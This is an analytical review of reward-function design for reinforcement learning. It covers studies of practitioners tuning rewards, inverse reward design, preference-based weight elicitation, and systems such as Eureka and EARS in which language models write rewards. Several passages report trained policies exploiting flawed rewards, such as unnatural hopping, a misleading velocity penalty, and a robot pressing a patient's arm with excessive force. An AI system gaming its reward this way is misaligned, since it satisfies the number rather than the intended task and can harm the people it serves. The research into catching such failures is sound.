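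Flawed reward functions also appear outside driving. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the functions supplied with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the supplied reward for their task, but two raters, both among the paper's authors, judged that all nine moved unnaturally. To find out whether the training method was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple programs, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned comparable rewards on tasks meant to teach walking and crawling without making the robot walk or crawl, so the fault was in the reward functions.

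No one has exactly replicated the observed sessions, though two smaller experiments come close. In a 2025 study on the same grid, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made reward functions. Without help, the practitioners picked the better one 65% of the time.

The second experiment used a new task, Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must touch down between two flags. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) recruited 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set eight reward weights. Participants saw 15 pairs of video clips and were told which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new return for every clip. They couldn't train a learner before submitting their weights.

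Six of them also saw a score for how well their weights matched the expert's preferences. Of the five who didn't, four designed reward functions whose trained landers never touched down on the pad. The fifth person's lander succeeded 99% of the time. These five changed their weights 50 times on average. Two of the four who failed made basic errors. One rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and the other rewarded it for crashing.

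A third failure is harder to spot. The table compares that person's weights with those of someone in the other group whose lander always succeeded. Negative weights on distance and tilt reward the lander for getting closer to the pad and becoming more upright.

| Term | Lander never reached the pad | Lander always reached the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from pad | −1 | −1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 |
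| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine, per step | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |

All the weights in the first column look sensible, and the rewards for landing and crashing are the same in both columns. The penalty for using an engine may explain the difference, although the weights for speed and tilt differ too. At 0.1 per step, firing one engine for 200 steps adds up to a penalty of 20, twice the reward of 10 for landing.

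Ten of the 11 participants chose dense reward functions, which made sense for this task. The other participant gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, and that lander reached the pad in only 17% of test runs.

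## Trials of methods that help a person design a reward

Even specialists often write faulty reward functions, so researchers have proposed several methods to make the job easier. Some make a robot more careful with a flawed reward function, and others help the designer write a better one. People have tried only some of these methods, so the evidence for them varies.

| Method | What the person supplies | Who has tried it |
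|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | One reward function | No one; the tests were simulations |
| Separate rewards | A reward function for each practice setting | Online workers, in five experiments |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A reward function, plus someone's ranking of behaviours | 11 specialists in each of two studies |
| Three-step process for non-experts | Objectives, causes and answers to questions | No one |
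| Targeted requests and questions | Demonstrations or comparisons | 12 people in each of two studies |

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer usually has a few situations in mind while writing a reward function, and the rewards it assigns may be meaningless in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider that the robot might encounter lava, so her function has no sensible value for it, and the robot may drive straight into it.

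In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written function as evidence about the function Alice intended. It assumes that she chose numbers that produce good behaviour in the settings she was thinking of, and that they may be wrong elsewhere. For each candidate for the intended function, the robot calculates

P(intended | written) ∝ P(intended) × e^(β × return) / Z

The return is what the robot's behaviour in the training setting would earn if the candidate were what Alice wanted. β represents how good the robot assumes she is at designing reward functions. Z sums the same exponential over all the functions she could have written, so a candidate can't gain probability just by giving every behaviour a high return.

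Suppose each step costs 1, and the training map has two routes to the target. One takes six steps on dirt, and the other takes four steps, two of them on grass. Alice writes a penalty of 2 per grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route. To keep the sums short, suppose the only penalties she could have written or intended are 2 and 0. With β = 1:

| Intended grass penalty | Return of dirt route | Return of grass route | Chance that Alice writes 2 |
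|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | −8 | 88% |
| 0 | −6 | −4 | 12% |

If the robot started out undecided, it now assigns an 88% probability to an intended penalty of 2. But it has learned nothing about lava, because the training map has none. A reward of −10, 0 or 10 per lava square would have led to the same behaviour, so all three remain as probable as before.

On a new map, the robot can take five steps, two of them across lava, or make an eight-step detour. The detour returns −8 whatever the reward for lava is. The short route returns −25, −5 or 15, depending on which of the three possible rewards for lava is correct. If the three are equally likely, the average is −5, so a robot that maximised the average return would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

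The tests used simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate sensor reading for each kind of terrain. It also avoided lava that showed up only as unfamiliar sensor data. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot cautious enough to avoid everything unfamiliar would also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. They suggest that it could ask the designer about such cases.

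The researchers supplied the reward functions in these tests, picking some at random, instead of having people design them. They also assumed a simple pattern of designer error. Real designers can make systematic errors, as when specialists in the hunger task neglected accumulated reward. The robot also needs information about which settings the designer considered. Participant P25's function works when food and water are close together, so it could be good evidence of what P25 wanted in that layout. If the robot assumed that P25 had also checked layouts with food and water in opposite corners, it would infer that P25 wanted it to stay at the water.

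### A separate reward for each setting

Designers who do consider many settings face another problem, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one setting can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward function for each setting. A program then combines them, using the assumption from inverse reward design that each function produces good behaviour in its own setting:

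P(intended | all written) ∝ P(intended) × P(written₁ | intended) × P(written₂ | intended) × …

The formula depends only on the behaviour that each function produces on its own map. If one map has no mud and the designer leaves the mud penalty at zero, that zero has no effect. Averaging the numbers would be simpler but wouldn't work, because it would treat the zero as the designer's judgement about mud.

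In the first experiment, 30 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, set sliders for a robot crossing five small maps. In the second, 60 workers did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods, writing a separate function for each setting and one function for all the settings at once. On average, separate functions took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, meaning the return lost in new settings compared with the best possible behaviour.

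Three further experiments, each with 80 workers, varied the difficulty of the maps, the number of terrain types on each map and the number of maps. The advantage was smaller across these experiments, where designing separate functions took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret.

The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types there was little to balance, and with all five each map was about as hard as the whole problem. The method clearly saved time only with five maps, not with three, seven or nine. It might therefore help little with the hunger task, where every layout involves the same four combinations of hunger and thirst.

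These experiments are the best evidence that a design method can help people without specialist training, since the workers needed only a good approval rating to take part. But the researchers showed the workers the correct route and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. This let Ratner and colleagues judge everyone by the same standard, and it also meant the workers did not have to decide what the robot should do.

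### Scoring agreement with another person's ranking

When a specialist writes a reward function on someone else's behalf, the specialist needs some way to check it against that person's wishes. Training a learner and watching the result is slow, and the result may depend on the algorithm. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani and colleagues, requires no training. A stakeholder ranks a set of behaviours, the reward function ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

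coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

The earlier driving example had four outcomes: success (10), parked (0), a crash (−50), and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash (4). That makes six pairs. The person and the reward function disagree only about whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is

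(5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) ≈ 0.67

If the designer removed the crash penalty, a crash would tie with staying parked at 0 and the gamble would return 9. Four pairs would then agree, one would disagree and one would be tied under the reward function:

(4 − 1) / √(6 × 5) ≈ 0.55

A perfect coefficient guarantees agreement only on the listed behaviours. If the stakeholder never ranks the gamble, the original function has a coefficient of 1. With the gamble included, a crash score of −100 is enough for a coefficient of 1, although the function would still rank driving above parking at any crash rate below one in 11. To check a tolerance of one crash in 10,000 drives, the list would have to include a gamble with odds close to that.

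Muslimani and colleagues proved that a designer can add potential-based shaping bonuses without changing the coefficient if all the compared behaviours start from the same situation and runs never end. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change it either.

The study in which 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for the hunger task tested the coefficient. Participants first saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and a choice counted as correct if learners did better with the chosen function.

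| Help provided | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.2 | 661 seconds |
| Coefficient for each function | 93% | 2.0 | 334 seconds |
| Coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.8 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also leave out the work of ranking the trajectories.

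The researchers generated the ranking from the task metric, the time spent without hunger, instead of having an expert rank the trajectories. They also used this metric to decide which choices were correct, so the coefficient gave participants a strong hint about the answer. The result shows that agreement on 12 trajectories can predict which function will train a better learner, which is useful because ranking 12 trajectories is much easier than training several learners. It doesn't show whether the coefficient works with the less consistent rankings that a person would give.

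The Lunar Lander study was closer to ordinary practice because participants tuned the weights themselves. The expert was one of the paper's authors, who watched 148 pairs of clips and chose the better landing in each. The six participants who saw the coefficient produced landers that reached the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. They also reported a workload about 30% lower.

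Both groups could see the return for every clip, so the coefficient only summarised information that everyone had. Its apparent effect is therefore surprisingly large, and the evidence for it is weak. One more success among the five unaided participants would have doubled their average, and the difference was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). The reward function supplied with Lunar Lander succeeded every time. Participants with the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, only slightly less often than the others.

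To avoid that labour, Muslimani and colleagues also let a program find the weights from the 148 comparisons. Its landers reached the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a program that used the standard summed-reward formula, a difference that could be due to chance. The new program maximises the average over all pairs of

tanh(α × (return of preferred clip − return of other clip))

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, and α sets how quickly it approaches those limits, so one badly mistaken answer can lower the average only slightly. With the standard formula, the penalty for contradicting an answer keeps growing, so the program may distort the weights to fit a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, as α grows without limit, mistakes don't change which reward function is best, provided that each comparison is more likely to get a correct answer than a wrong one. That condition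 could fail if people believed stable ground was slippery.

### Three steps for people who aren't specialists

The coefficient helps people who can already write a reward function. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a three-step process meant to help people who can't.

The person first lists the objectives of the task and asks why each one matters, repeating the question until the answers are things they value for their own sake. They then choose something measurable for each. For a drive, Shi and Knox give these examples:

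| Initial objective | Why it matters | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Saves time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls; take fuel-efficient routes | Saves money | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Avoids collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Avoids discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

Asking why should help people separate ends from means. The objectives that people forgot in Bond and colleagues' experiments often mixed the two. The answers may also bring new objectives to mind. However, the step begins by telling people to list all their objectives, and those experiments found that people miss about half of them.

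Choosing the measures is no easier. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a poor measure of collisions because a car may barely slow down when it knocks over a cyclist, but jolts sharply when it makes an emergency stop to avoid one. Shi and Knox recommend using several measures for an objective when a learner could cheat on a single measure.

The second step shortens the list. The person or an expert draws a graph of which measures cause which others and gives each measure a cost. A measure is *covered* if it is in the reward function or if all of its direct causes are covered. A standard algorithm for network flows then finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything the person cares about.

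For example, suppose hard braking and hard cornering are the only causes of discomfort in the graph. Each costs $1 per trip to record, and a passenger survey costs $5. Recording both is the cheapest cover, at $2. Recording only the braking would leave discomfort uncovered, because hard cornering could still cause it.

This saves money, but it can put means back into the reward function. Suppose the graph lists hard braking as the only direct cause of both discomfort and collisions. Braking then covers both, so the algorithm may select it alone. But hard braking increases discomfort while preventing some collisions. With a single weight on braking, the designer can only encourage or discourage it everywhere. Shi and Knox assume that someone can determine the causes, which may be harder for a non-expert than choosing the weights.

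The third step finds the weights by asking the person to choose between imaginary trips. Each answer rules out some possible weights, and the next question is chosen to rule out about half of the rest. Answers to trade-off questions like these adjust better to the range of options than direct ratings of importance do, though they have their own biases.

When the reward function includes only time and cost, the one unknown is the dollar value of a minute. Suppose a passenger would pay up to $0.70 to save a minute, and the possible values run from $0 to $2. The table shows the results when the passenger answers every question correctly and when the first answer is a mistake.

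| Question | Pay this to save 10 minutes? | Values left | After a first mistake: pay this? | Values left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10: no | $0 to $1 | $10: yes (mistake) | $1 to $2 |
| 2 | $5: yes | $0.50 to $1 | $15: no | $1 to $1.50 |
| 3 | $7.50: no | $0.50 to $0.75 | $12.50: no | $1 to $1.25 |
| 4 | $6.25: yes | $0.63 to $0.75 | $11.25: no | $1 to $1.13 |

After the mistake, the passenger answers every question correctly, yet the estimate converges on $1, which is 43% too high. No later question concerns values below $1, so the later answers cannot reveal the error. Shi and Knox correctly describe the remaining region of weights as "conflict-free", since no two answers in the table contradict each other, but the region excludes the true value.

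With more terms, the possible weights form a many-sided region instead of a line. One version of the method cuts the region through its *analytic centre*, the point where the product of the distances to all the sides is largest. According to *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), this cut divides the region into two parts of roughly equal volume.

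The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of terms, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the acceptable error. With five terms, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 45 questions, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring a constant factor. A person who answers each question correctly 95% of the time has only a 10% chance of getting all 45 right. A late mistake does less harm than an early one, because the region is already small.

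Market researchers have long used the same kind of questionnaire to find out what buyers value in a product, and have run into the same problem. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) warn in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that mistaken answers can propagate, and propose a version of the method that allows for mistakes. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* also reports that the original method performs worse when people make many mistakes.

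The remedy is to lower the probability of the excluded values instead of discarding them. If a program assumed that one answer in ten is wrong, then after the four answers on the right-hand side of the table it would still give a 44% probability to values below $1. It would therefore have good reason to ask about them again. In an online experiment with 500 people and in simulations, *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* found that a questionnaire designed to withstand mistakes outperformed existing ones in most cases.

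Shi and Knox could adopt a similar correction, but they would lose the guarantee of a conflict-free region. More importantly, no non-expert has tried their process. Their paper contains proofs and algorithms but no experiments, not even simulated ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) tests a related method on three complex tasks, but the answers came from a known reward function or a language model.

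### Robots that request what they are missing

Two studies from 2026 did involve people, and in both the researchers tried to direct participants' attention to what the robot had not yet learned. The robot had to carry a mug across a table, keep it upright and low, and stay away from a laptop and a person.

Someone who guides the robot arm by hand may keep the mug upright every time but pass the laptop at varying distances. Perhaps they don't care about the laptop, or were concentrating on the mug. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a program that looks for features, such as the distance to the laptop, that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares this variation with the variation in demonstrations by simulated people who either do or don't attend to the feature, and selects the features that the person probably neglected. The robot then requests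 more demonstrations that focus on those features. When the program works out the reward function, it relies on the new demonstrations for the neglected features and on the old ones for the rest.

Twelve people with moderate experience of robots taught a real arm under three conditions. The researchers scored the resulting reward functions on a scale where the gap between the worst and best available trajectories is 1. Three extra demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 on average when the request for them named the neglected feature. The score fell by 0.018 when the request gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed how it would currently do the task.

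These changes are small, and most of the benefit seems to have come from how the researchers weighted the new demonstrations. When they used the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload, and participants didn't clearly prefer it. The message was also ambiguous. Some people who heard that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop moved the arm as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance, which put the arm closer to the laptop than before.

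Comparisons avoid that ambiguity because the robot generates the behaviour and the person only chooses. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Asking Smarter Questions*, the program keeps what it learned about well-taught features but starts over on the neglected ones. It also assumes that features a language model classifies as irrelevant have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare the two trajectories that should reduce its uncertainty the most. It can also show a message naming the feature to focus on.

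In simulation, the new starting assumptions raised the score by 13.0% after five questions compared with standard question selection, and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. The researchers then tested the assumptions and the message on 12 people, who answered ten questions for each task. The assumptions and the message each improved the learned reward function significantly, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The message also lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a scale of 100.

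This is stronger evidence than the earlier study's, but the test was easier. A simulated teacher gave the original demonstrations, and the researchers told the program which feature the teacher had neglected. In simulations where the program had to identify the neglected feature itself, it sometimes discarded correct information about a feature the teacher had covered well.

Another drawback of focusing on one feature is that the person doesn't reveal how to trade it off against others. A person who attends only to the laptop shows that the robot should stay away from it, but not how far the robot should tilt the mug to do so. In simulations with one neglected feature, the message improved results over the first few questions, but they then declined. One participant in Merker and colleagues' study was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The researchers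 suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so.

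## Trials of language models that write rewards from instructions

Robots that ask well-chosen questions still need a person to answer them, but a language model can produce a reward from a written instruction alone. It can either judge each run of behaviour or write a reward function as code. Researchers published influential trials of both approaches in 2023, using models that are now several generations old. Newer systems keep the same overall design but change most of the components.

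### A model that judges behaviour

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3 to judge whether a program negotiated in the style a user wanted, such as "versatile", which many people could recognise but few could define in a formula. After each practice negotiation, GPT-3 received a description of the task, a few examples of what the user wanted, a record of the negotiation, and a question about whether the program had behaved as the user wished. The program received a reward of 1 if GPT-3 answered "yes" and 0 if it answered "no".

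For most tests, the researchers wrote a precise rule to stand for the user's wish, kept it from GPT-3, and used it to check the results:

| Task | GPT-3's judgements that were correct | Accuracy of the learner | Accuracy of a learner trained on the rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a split of money | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Choosing outcomes in two-player games | 61% | 88% | 100% |
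| Negotiating over objects in a set style | 90% | 80% | 84% |

In the two-player games, the learner did better than its judge, GPT-3, because the learner had to find only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 had to avoid naming any wrong ones.

In the money task, one user might reject any offer below 30% and another any offer below 60%. GPT-3 judged offers accurately when given a single example with a short explanation of the user's reasons, but without the explanation its accuracy fell by 32% on average.

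Ten people also tried the method on negotiation styles of their own choosing, such as polite or ambitious. Each picked three sample negotiations, labelled them and explained the labels. They later rated the learner's match to their style at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for a learner trained on the reversed labels. This comparison is a weak test, because a learner with no particular style would probably also have beaten one trained to do the opposite of what the user wanted.

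Judging every run this way is slow. Kwon and colleagues had too little access to GPT-3 to query it throughout training, so for the two simpler tasks they collected its answers in advance. The problem is much worse in robot simulators. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one that runs 2,048 copies of a task on a single graphics card, at more than 30,000 frames per second. Ordinary code can score every frame at that speed, which is a good reason to have the language model write that code instead of judging the runs itself.

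### Eureka's loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error that specialists go through by hand. Their system, also called Eureka, repeats four steps:

1. **Draft.** GPT-4 reads a short task description and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward function removed, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. **Train.** A learner trains on each draft that runs without errors. The task metric, which comes with the benchmark, scores the resulting policies and picks the best draft.
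3. **Read the statistics.** A program lists how each term of the best draft, and the task metric, changed in the course of training.
4. **Revise.** GPT-4 receives the best draft with these statistics and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka can try 400 reward functions for one task, with 16 in each round and five rounds in each of five runs. The people in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four each. Statistics on each term of the reward function help Eureka because the task metric alone doesn't show which term is at fault. When Ma and colleagues removed these statistics, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

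The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts interpretable code among the benefits of this approach. But the names of the terms can mislead. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 revises a reward for turning an object in a robot hand and adds an "angular velocity penalty". Whenever the object's speed of rotation is above 0.5, the function subtracts

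0.2 × e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

The penalty is about 0.2 just above the threshold but about 0.0001 at a speed of 2, so it almost disappears when the object spins fast. Someone who read only the names would think the function discourages fast spinning. The mistake wouldn't show up in the task metric either, as long as the object ended up facing the right way.

### The human rewards that Eureka beat

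Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. According to the paper's main text, however, Eureka did as well as or better than the human rewards on 24 tasks, which is 83% of the 29. The share on which it did better may therefore be smaller.

The experts were the researchers who had built the benchmarks. Nobody had asked them to compete or given them 400 attempts. Twenty of the 29 tasks come from Bi-DexHands, a set of two-handed tasks meant to help researchers develop learning algorithms. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) describes the design that the Bi-DexHands rewards share: the distance from each hand to the place where it should grip, the object's distance and rotation from its target, and a penalty that keeps the movements smooth. Sharing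 one design across many tasks is sensible for a benchmark, but it probably doesn't produce the best reward an expert could write for any one task.

Ma and colleagues kept the benchmarks' training settings, which had been tuned to make the human rewards work well. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that this could put any other reward function at a real disadvantage. Ma and colleagues also trained five new learners on each final function, so a single lucky run couldn't determine the result.

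The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. For nine of the tasks, the score is

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task metric. If that gives 10, the human reward 11 and Eureka 12, Eureka scores 2, twice the human score, although the three results are close together.

A person had already supplied the task metric, which Eureka used to choose the best rewards and Ma and colleagues then used to compare Eureka with the experts. The experiment shows that a language model with a lot of computing power can find rewards that train a robot well when someone has already turned the aim into a number. It is a much weaker test of whether the model can work out the aim from an instruction.

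### Better searches, similar results

Eureka needs many attempts because most of the reward functions it drafts are poor. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average draft fails. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of one round on a button-pressing task, in which the best of eight drafts led to 89% success and the worst to none.

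Later systems use more sophisticated search methods. *RF-Agent* (2026), for instance, keeps earlier attempts in a tree, so the language model can return to a promising one instead of always revising the latest winner. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions and recombines them, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, but otherwise no method was consistently ahead.

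The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices and found that only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model its last four turns
- summarising the feedback it receives
- picking winners by task success
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one

They then changed one existing method a setting at a time, stopped after 24 configurations, and produced the two highest-ranked methods in the comparison. This suggests to me that much of the complexity added since Eureka helps little.

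A search can also settle on a reward function too early in training. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained learner, trained each copy briefly on a different reward function, and compared the results. On a cabinet task for a simulated robot arm, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a dense reward that helped a beginner, while later ones favoured a reward closer to the real task. Training briefly on the dense reward and then switching raised the final success score from 0.02 to 0.16, averaged over eight runs. When a language model wrote the rewards, the best schedule varied between sets of candidates.

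### Watching how the robot does it

A success rate doesn't distinguish between pushing a package to its destination and throwing it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this by bringing back the judging model. GPT-5, which can interpret images as well as text, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions. After training, it uses videos of each policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains each score. The system keeps the reward function with the best average score, and GPT-5 revises the code and the list of subtasks. Judging stays manageable because GPT-5 sees only a few videos per policy.

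In one case, a humanoid robot was supposed to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its chest. GPT-5 detected this and changed the code so that the reward for moving the package forwards was proportional to the weaker of the two hand contacts. If the left hand's contact scores 0.9 and the right hand's 0.1, the reward is scaled by 0.1 rather than by the average of 0.5, so pushing with one hand earns little. Over the rounds, the policy's alignment with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, though the package had been reaching its destination almost from the start.

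| Reward function | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Human, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The alignment scores come from another model, GPT-4.1, which rated how well videos matched the instruction. The Reward Design Agent had used a similar model's evaluations to select its rewards, so it had the same kind of advantage on these scores that Eureka had on the task metric. People might have rated the videos differently.

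In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors rated videos of trained policies. Their ratings of whether the robot had completed the task agreed well with the benchmark on simple tabletop tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but less well on tasks in which a robot cares for a patient (0.36) and on humanoid tasks (0.26). Some of what matters in these harder tasks doesn't show on video. One policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

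The Reward Design Agent also repeated an old mistake when it wrote rewards for a humanoid that had to catch a basketball and throw it into the basket. The reward for catching discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw.

### Instructions about order and manner

People often care about the order in which a robot does things. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (February 2026), Qian, Diaz and colleagues had GPT-4o write two reward functions for each task. The high-level function scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous subtask, and the low-level function scores each movement, given the current subtask.

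In a simulated rescue, the instruction was to deliver all the supplies of one type before starting on another. Like the shuttle bus owner's wish, this refers to the past, so a single reward function can't express it if the robot's situation doesn't include what it delivered last. The high-level reward solves this by taking the previous subtask into account.

Thirty non-experts watched videos of the robots and rated from 1 to 5 how well the robots followed the written instructions. They didn't know which method had produced the behavior in each video.

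| What people rated | Two reward functions | One reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finishing one type of supply first | 4.76 | 2.42 |
| Rescue: overall | 4.64 | 3.46 |
| Kitchen: chopping in the requested order | 4.47 | 1.70 |

Both methods received similar ratings for avoiding danger zones in the rescue, as expected, because a robot's current situation shows whether it is carrying supplies.

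In the kitchen, one reward function could have expressed the order, but only one of GPT-4o's attempts did so. The code had to infer from coordinates whether the robot was chopping an onion, whereas with two levels, "chop onion" was already on the list of subtasks. A good vocabulary of subtasks seems to have helped as much as the extra expressive power.

The researchers had prepared that vocabulary by supplying the subtasks and a reward for completing the task, and they wrote separate instructions about order and manner. The ratings cover only robots that completed the task. The study is good evidence that a language model can translate a careful, well-organised instruction, but it didn't test instructions written by passengers or patients.

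### A model that answers the comparisons

All these methods except Kwon and colleagues' ask a language model to choose numbers, which people also find hard. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, from September 2026, introduces a method called EARS that asks for comparisons instead. First, two copies of Gemini 3, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, hold a structured conversation to agree on a few measurable quantities and a likely range for each. For rules on pandemic lockdowns, the quantities might include the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the rules.

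A program then generates pairs of outcomes by drawing random totals within those ranges, with the outcomes in each pair differing in at most two quantities. Gemini reads the written instruction and chooses the better outcome three times, and the majority answer counts. The program then finds weights that fit the answers. This process doesn't require training a learner or trying out a bad policy on a real patient.

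The tests used reward functions that earlier researchers had written, two for each of three tasks. A language model wrote two descriptions of each function. The realistic description resembles what a careful person might write. The detailed one came from a model that had seen the code. The table shows each new reward function's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient with the original (1 is complete agreement). "Direct" means Gemini wrote the whole function itself.

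| Aim | Realistic, direct | Realistic, EARS | Detailed, direct | Detailed, EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: low health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lockdowns: few critical cases, light and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: high average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did better in nearly all settings. The main exception was a traffic task that combined speed, safe distances and gentle acceleration. With the realistic description, direct prompting scored 0.27 and EARS did worse. Both scored poorly with the detailed description (0.17 and 0.20).

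The original reward function may partly explain why both methods scored badly. It gives 0 for a collision but can give less than 0 for driving without one. If the cars keep their distance, travel at a speed worth 0.5 and have an average acceleration of 0.8, they earn 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, less than they would for crashing. A model that sensibly ranks crashes last will therefore rank some outcomes differently from this function. This doesn't explain why EARS scored worse than direct prompting. EARS draws each quantity independently, so its questions may have described traffic that could never occur, and it can only add up weighted quantities, whereas direct prompting can produce any formula. Chance may also have affected the figures, which are averages of three runs.

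This method requires many calls to the model. With three answers per comparison, 1,000 comparisons take 3,000 calls. That probably still takes little compute compared with training hundreds of policies, as Eureka does.

### Repairing a vague instruction or filling it in

If two people give the same short instruction but want different things, a model given only that instruction can choose a plausible reward, but not one that is right for both. The EARS experiments come close to testing this, because each task had two possible aims. With no description of the aim, Gemini's reward functions scored 0.67 against the aim of fast traffic, which is a fair guess, but only 0.16 against the aim of low health risks from insulin, which is nearly useless. The realistic descriptions raised these scores to 0.94 and 0.27.

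Extra detail didn't reliably help direct prompting. On two of the four aims in the table, the detailed description gave a lower score than the realistic one, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The detailed insulin description mentioned a "non-linear transformation" of blood glucose without giving the formula, so Gemini had to make one up. Yet EARS scored 0.85 on that aim with the realistic description, so that description implied much more than direct prompting had extracted.

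A language model can't recover details that the instruction leaves out. One of the realistic lockdown descriptions asks for strict measures only if critical cases are "becoming significant". In the original reward function, an extra 1% of the population in a critical condition is exactly as bad as the strictest lockdown. In a country of 10 million, that is 100,000 people. Another person could have written the same sentence with 10,000 people in mind. Any weighting the model puts in the code is its own, and the person may never learn that there was a choice to make.

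Such gaps are harder to find when the model also supplies the task metric. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* derives its metric from the text that describes the task, so an aim that the text leaves out may be missing from both the reward function and the metric.

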